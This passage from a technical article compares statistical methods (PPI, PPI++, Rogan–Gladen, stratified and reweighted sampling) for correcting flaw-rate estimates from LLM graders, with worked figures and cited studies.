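This estimator uses only the human labels when λ = 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. The best λ falls towards zero as J does, so a useless grader has almost no influence on the estimate. Rogan–Gladen instead divides by J, which is nearly zero for a useless grader.

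*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples Rogan–Gladen has a higher variance than PPI unless the judge is perfect. The next table applies the published formulas to a true rate of 6.25%, with 10,000 graded outputs and 1,000 randomly chosen labelled ones. Its figures are the distance from the estimate to each end of the 95% interval.

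| | s = 0.5, k = 0.98 | s = 0.9, k = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| PPI | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| PPI++ | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |

PPI++ benefits a little even from the weak grader. With the strong grader, all three methods do far better than labels alone.

The gap between methods can be much larger when there are few human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using two judges and 41 to 49 human votes per pair. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. A 96-point interval covers nearly the whole 100-point scale, so it is too wide to be useful.

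PPI requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of those being graded. Suppose an evaluator instead labels a set in which half the outputs are flawed, to get a good estimate of s. With s = 0.5 and k = 0.98, 25% of that set are misses and 1% are false alarms, so PPI would add 24 points to the flagged 5% and report 29%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 6.25%, because s and k don't depend on how common flaws are. This is why *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* favours Rogan–Gladen, while Chen, Lu and colleagues, who assume random labelling, favour PPI++.

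*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a third method, which estimates t, s and the false-alarm rate together but restricts the last two to a range that the labelled data make plausible. On unsafe answers from an older model, Alpaca-7B, its mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, and up to 30% lower when the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gain was largest with few labels. If the range is wrong, more data won't remove the resulting bias.

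### When correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when a grader flags flawed and sound outputs at nearly the same rate, which is most likely when the flaws are subtle. If a grader flags 10% of flawed outputs and 5% of sound ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.05, so a one-point change in the overall flagged rate moves the estimated share of flawed outputs by 20 points.

The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails with too few labels. When Ravikumar applied it to film recommendations, three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. His figures suggest that the cause was a single false alarm among 40 titles from the catalogue, though he attributes the result to having only three labelled titles from outside it. That false alarm put the estimated false-alarm rate at 2.5%, which is higher than the 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0% of recommendations that the judge had flagged for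 three of the models. In Crayton's study, 48 labels per prompt gave a corrected difference between −14.6 and +19.7 points.

A flagged rate of zero, as with the food-ordering agent's release gate, can't be scaled up to estimate the true flaw rate. If k is 1, Rogan–Gladen returns zero for any positive detection rate s, and if s is also zero, it divides zero by zero. Only the human labels are then informative.

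The hardest failure to notice is a difference in detection rate between the labelled outputs and the graded ones. This happens when s is estimated from planted flaws and the real flaws are subtler, or when the labelled set is old and a newer model makes different mistakes. When s is unknown, evaluators can at least report a range of true rates. For a flagged rate of 5% and k = 0.98, detection rates from 0.2 to 0.9 give true rates from 16.7% down to 3.4%.

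A faulty labelling procedure can also hide misses. In Ravikumar's first round, the annotator saw only the catalogue entries that the matching program under test had retrieved. If the program had failed to find the right entry, the annotator couldn't find it either, so the program appeared to recognise every genuine title. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search. More generally, no correction can recover flaws that the labellers overlook.

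### Choosing what people label when flaws are rare

If people check only the outputs that the grader flagged, where most of the visible flaws are, they can measure how many flags are false but not how many flaws the grader missed. This was the case in the jailbreak study, where people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had scored high.

A better design samples from both groups. If v is the share of flagged outputs that are truly flawed, and w is the share of passed outputs that are, then

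t = p·v + (1 − p)·w

The weak grader above flags 500 of 10,000 outputs and passes the other 9,500. About 62% of the flagged outputs are flawed, compared with 3.3% of the passed ones. But because the passed group is so much larger, both groups contain the same number of flawed outputs, about 312.

Most of the uncertainty is about the passed outputs, so most of the labels should go there, even though labellers will find few flaws per hour. Splitting 1,000 labels equally between flagged and passed outputs gives a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points, no better than labelling 1,000 outputs at random. Labelling 125 flagged outputs and 875 passed ones narrows the interval to about ±1.2 points.

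Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more flexible version that Pinterest uses to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Each day, a program samples posts with a probability that depends on their number of views and a risk score from another model, and a language model labels them. Each sampled post is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a post that is a hundred times less likely to be drawn than another with the same number of views counts a hundred times as much. A small constant added to every risk score gives even harmless-looking posts some chance of selection.

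People label a random part of the same sample to estimate s and k. The team normally reports uncorrected rates, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or when the language model's labels differ too much from people's. This is reasonable for tracking trends, since a constant detection rate cancels out of relative changes. But if violations become subtler and the detection rate falls, the uncorrected trend will look like an improvement until the human labels reveal the drop in detection.

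Risk scores help less with subtle flaws, which tend to get low scores. The sample will contain few of them, each with a large weight, so the estimate can jump when one appears. Dobi and colleagues watch for this by tracking the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted posts that would give the same precision.

Evaluators can also choose test inputs that are more likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for models that almost never fail. It repeatedly shifts the sampling towards inputs on which the model has failed, then reweights the results to estimate the failure rate on ordinary inputs. It also keeps some ordinary inputs in the sample so that no single result gets an enormous weight.

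*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests a related method on code written by fine-tuned models. The method makes failures more common, finds out what they look like, and estimates how often they occur normally. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures for most of the models and tasks. But when the amplified failures included few of the kinds that occur normally, related reweighted estimates fell far below the true rate, or far above it if one rare failure turned up.

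The same applies to audits that deliberately collect difficult cases. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's flags on the neutral prompt were correct in a sample enriched with hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. A hard sample helps identify the flaws a grader misses, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are missed unless the selection probabilities are known.
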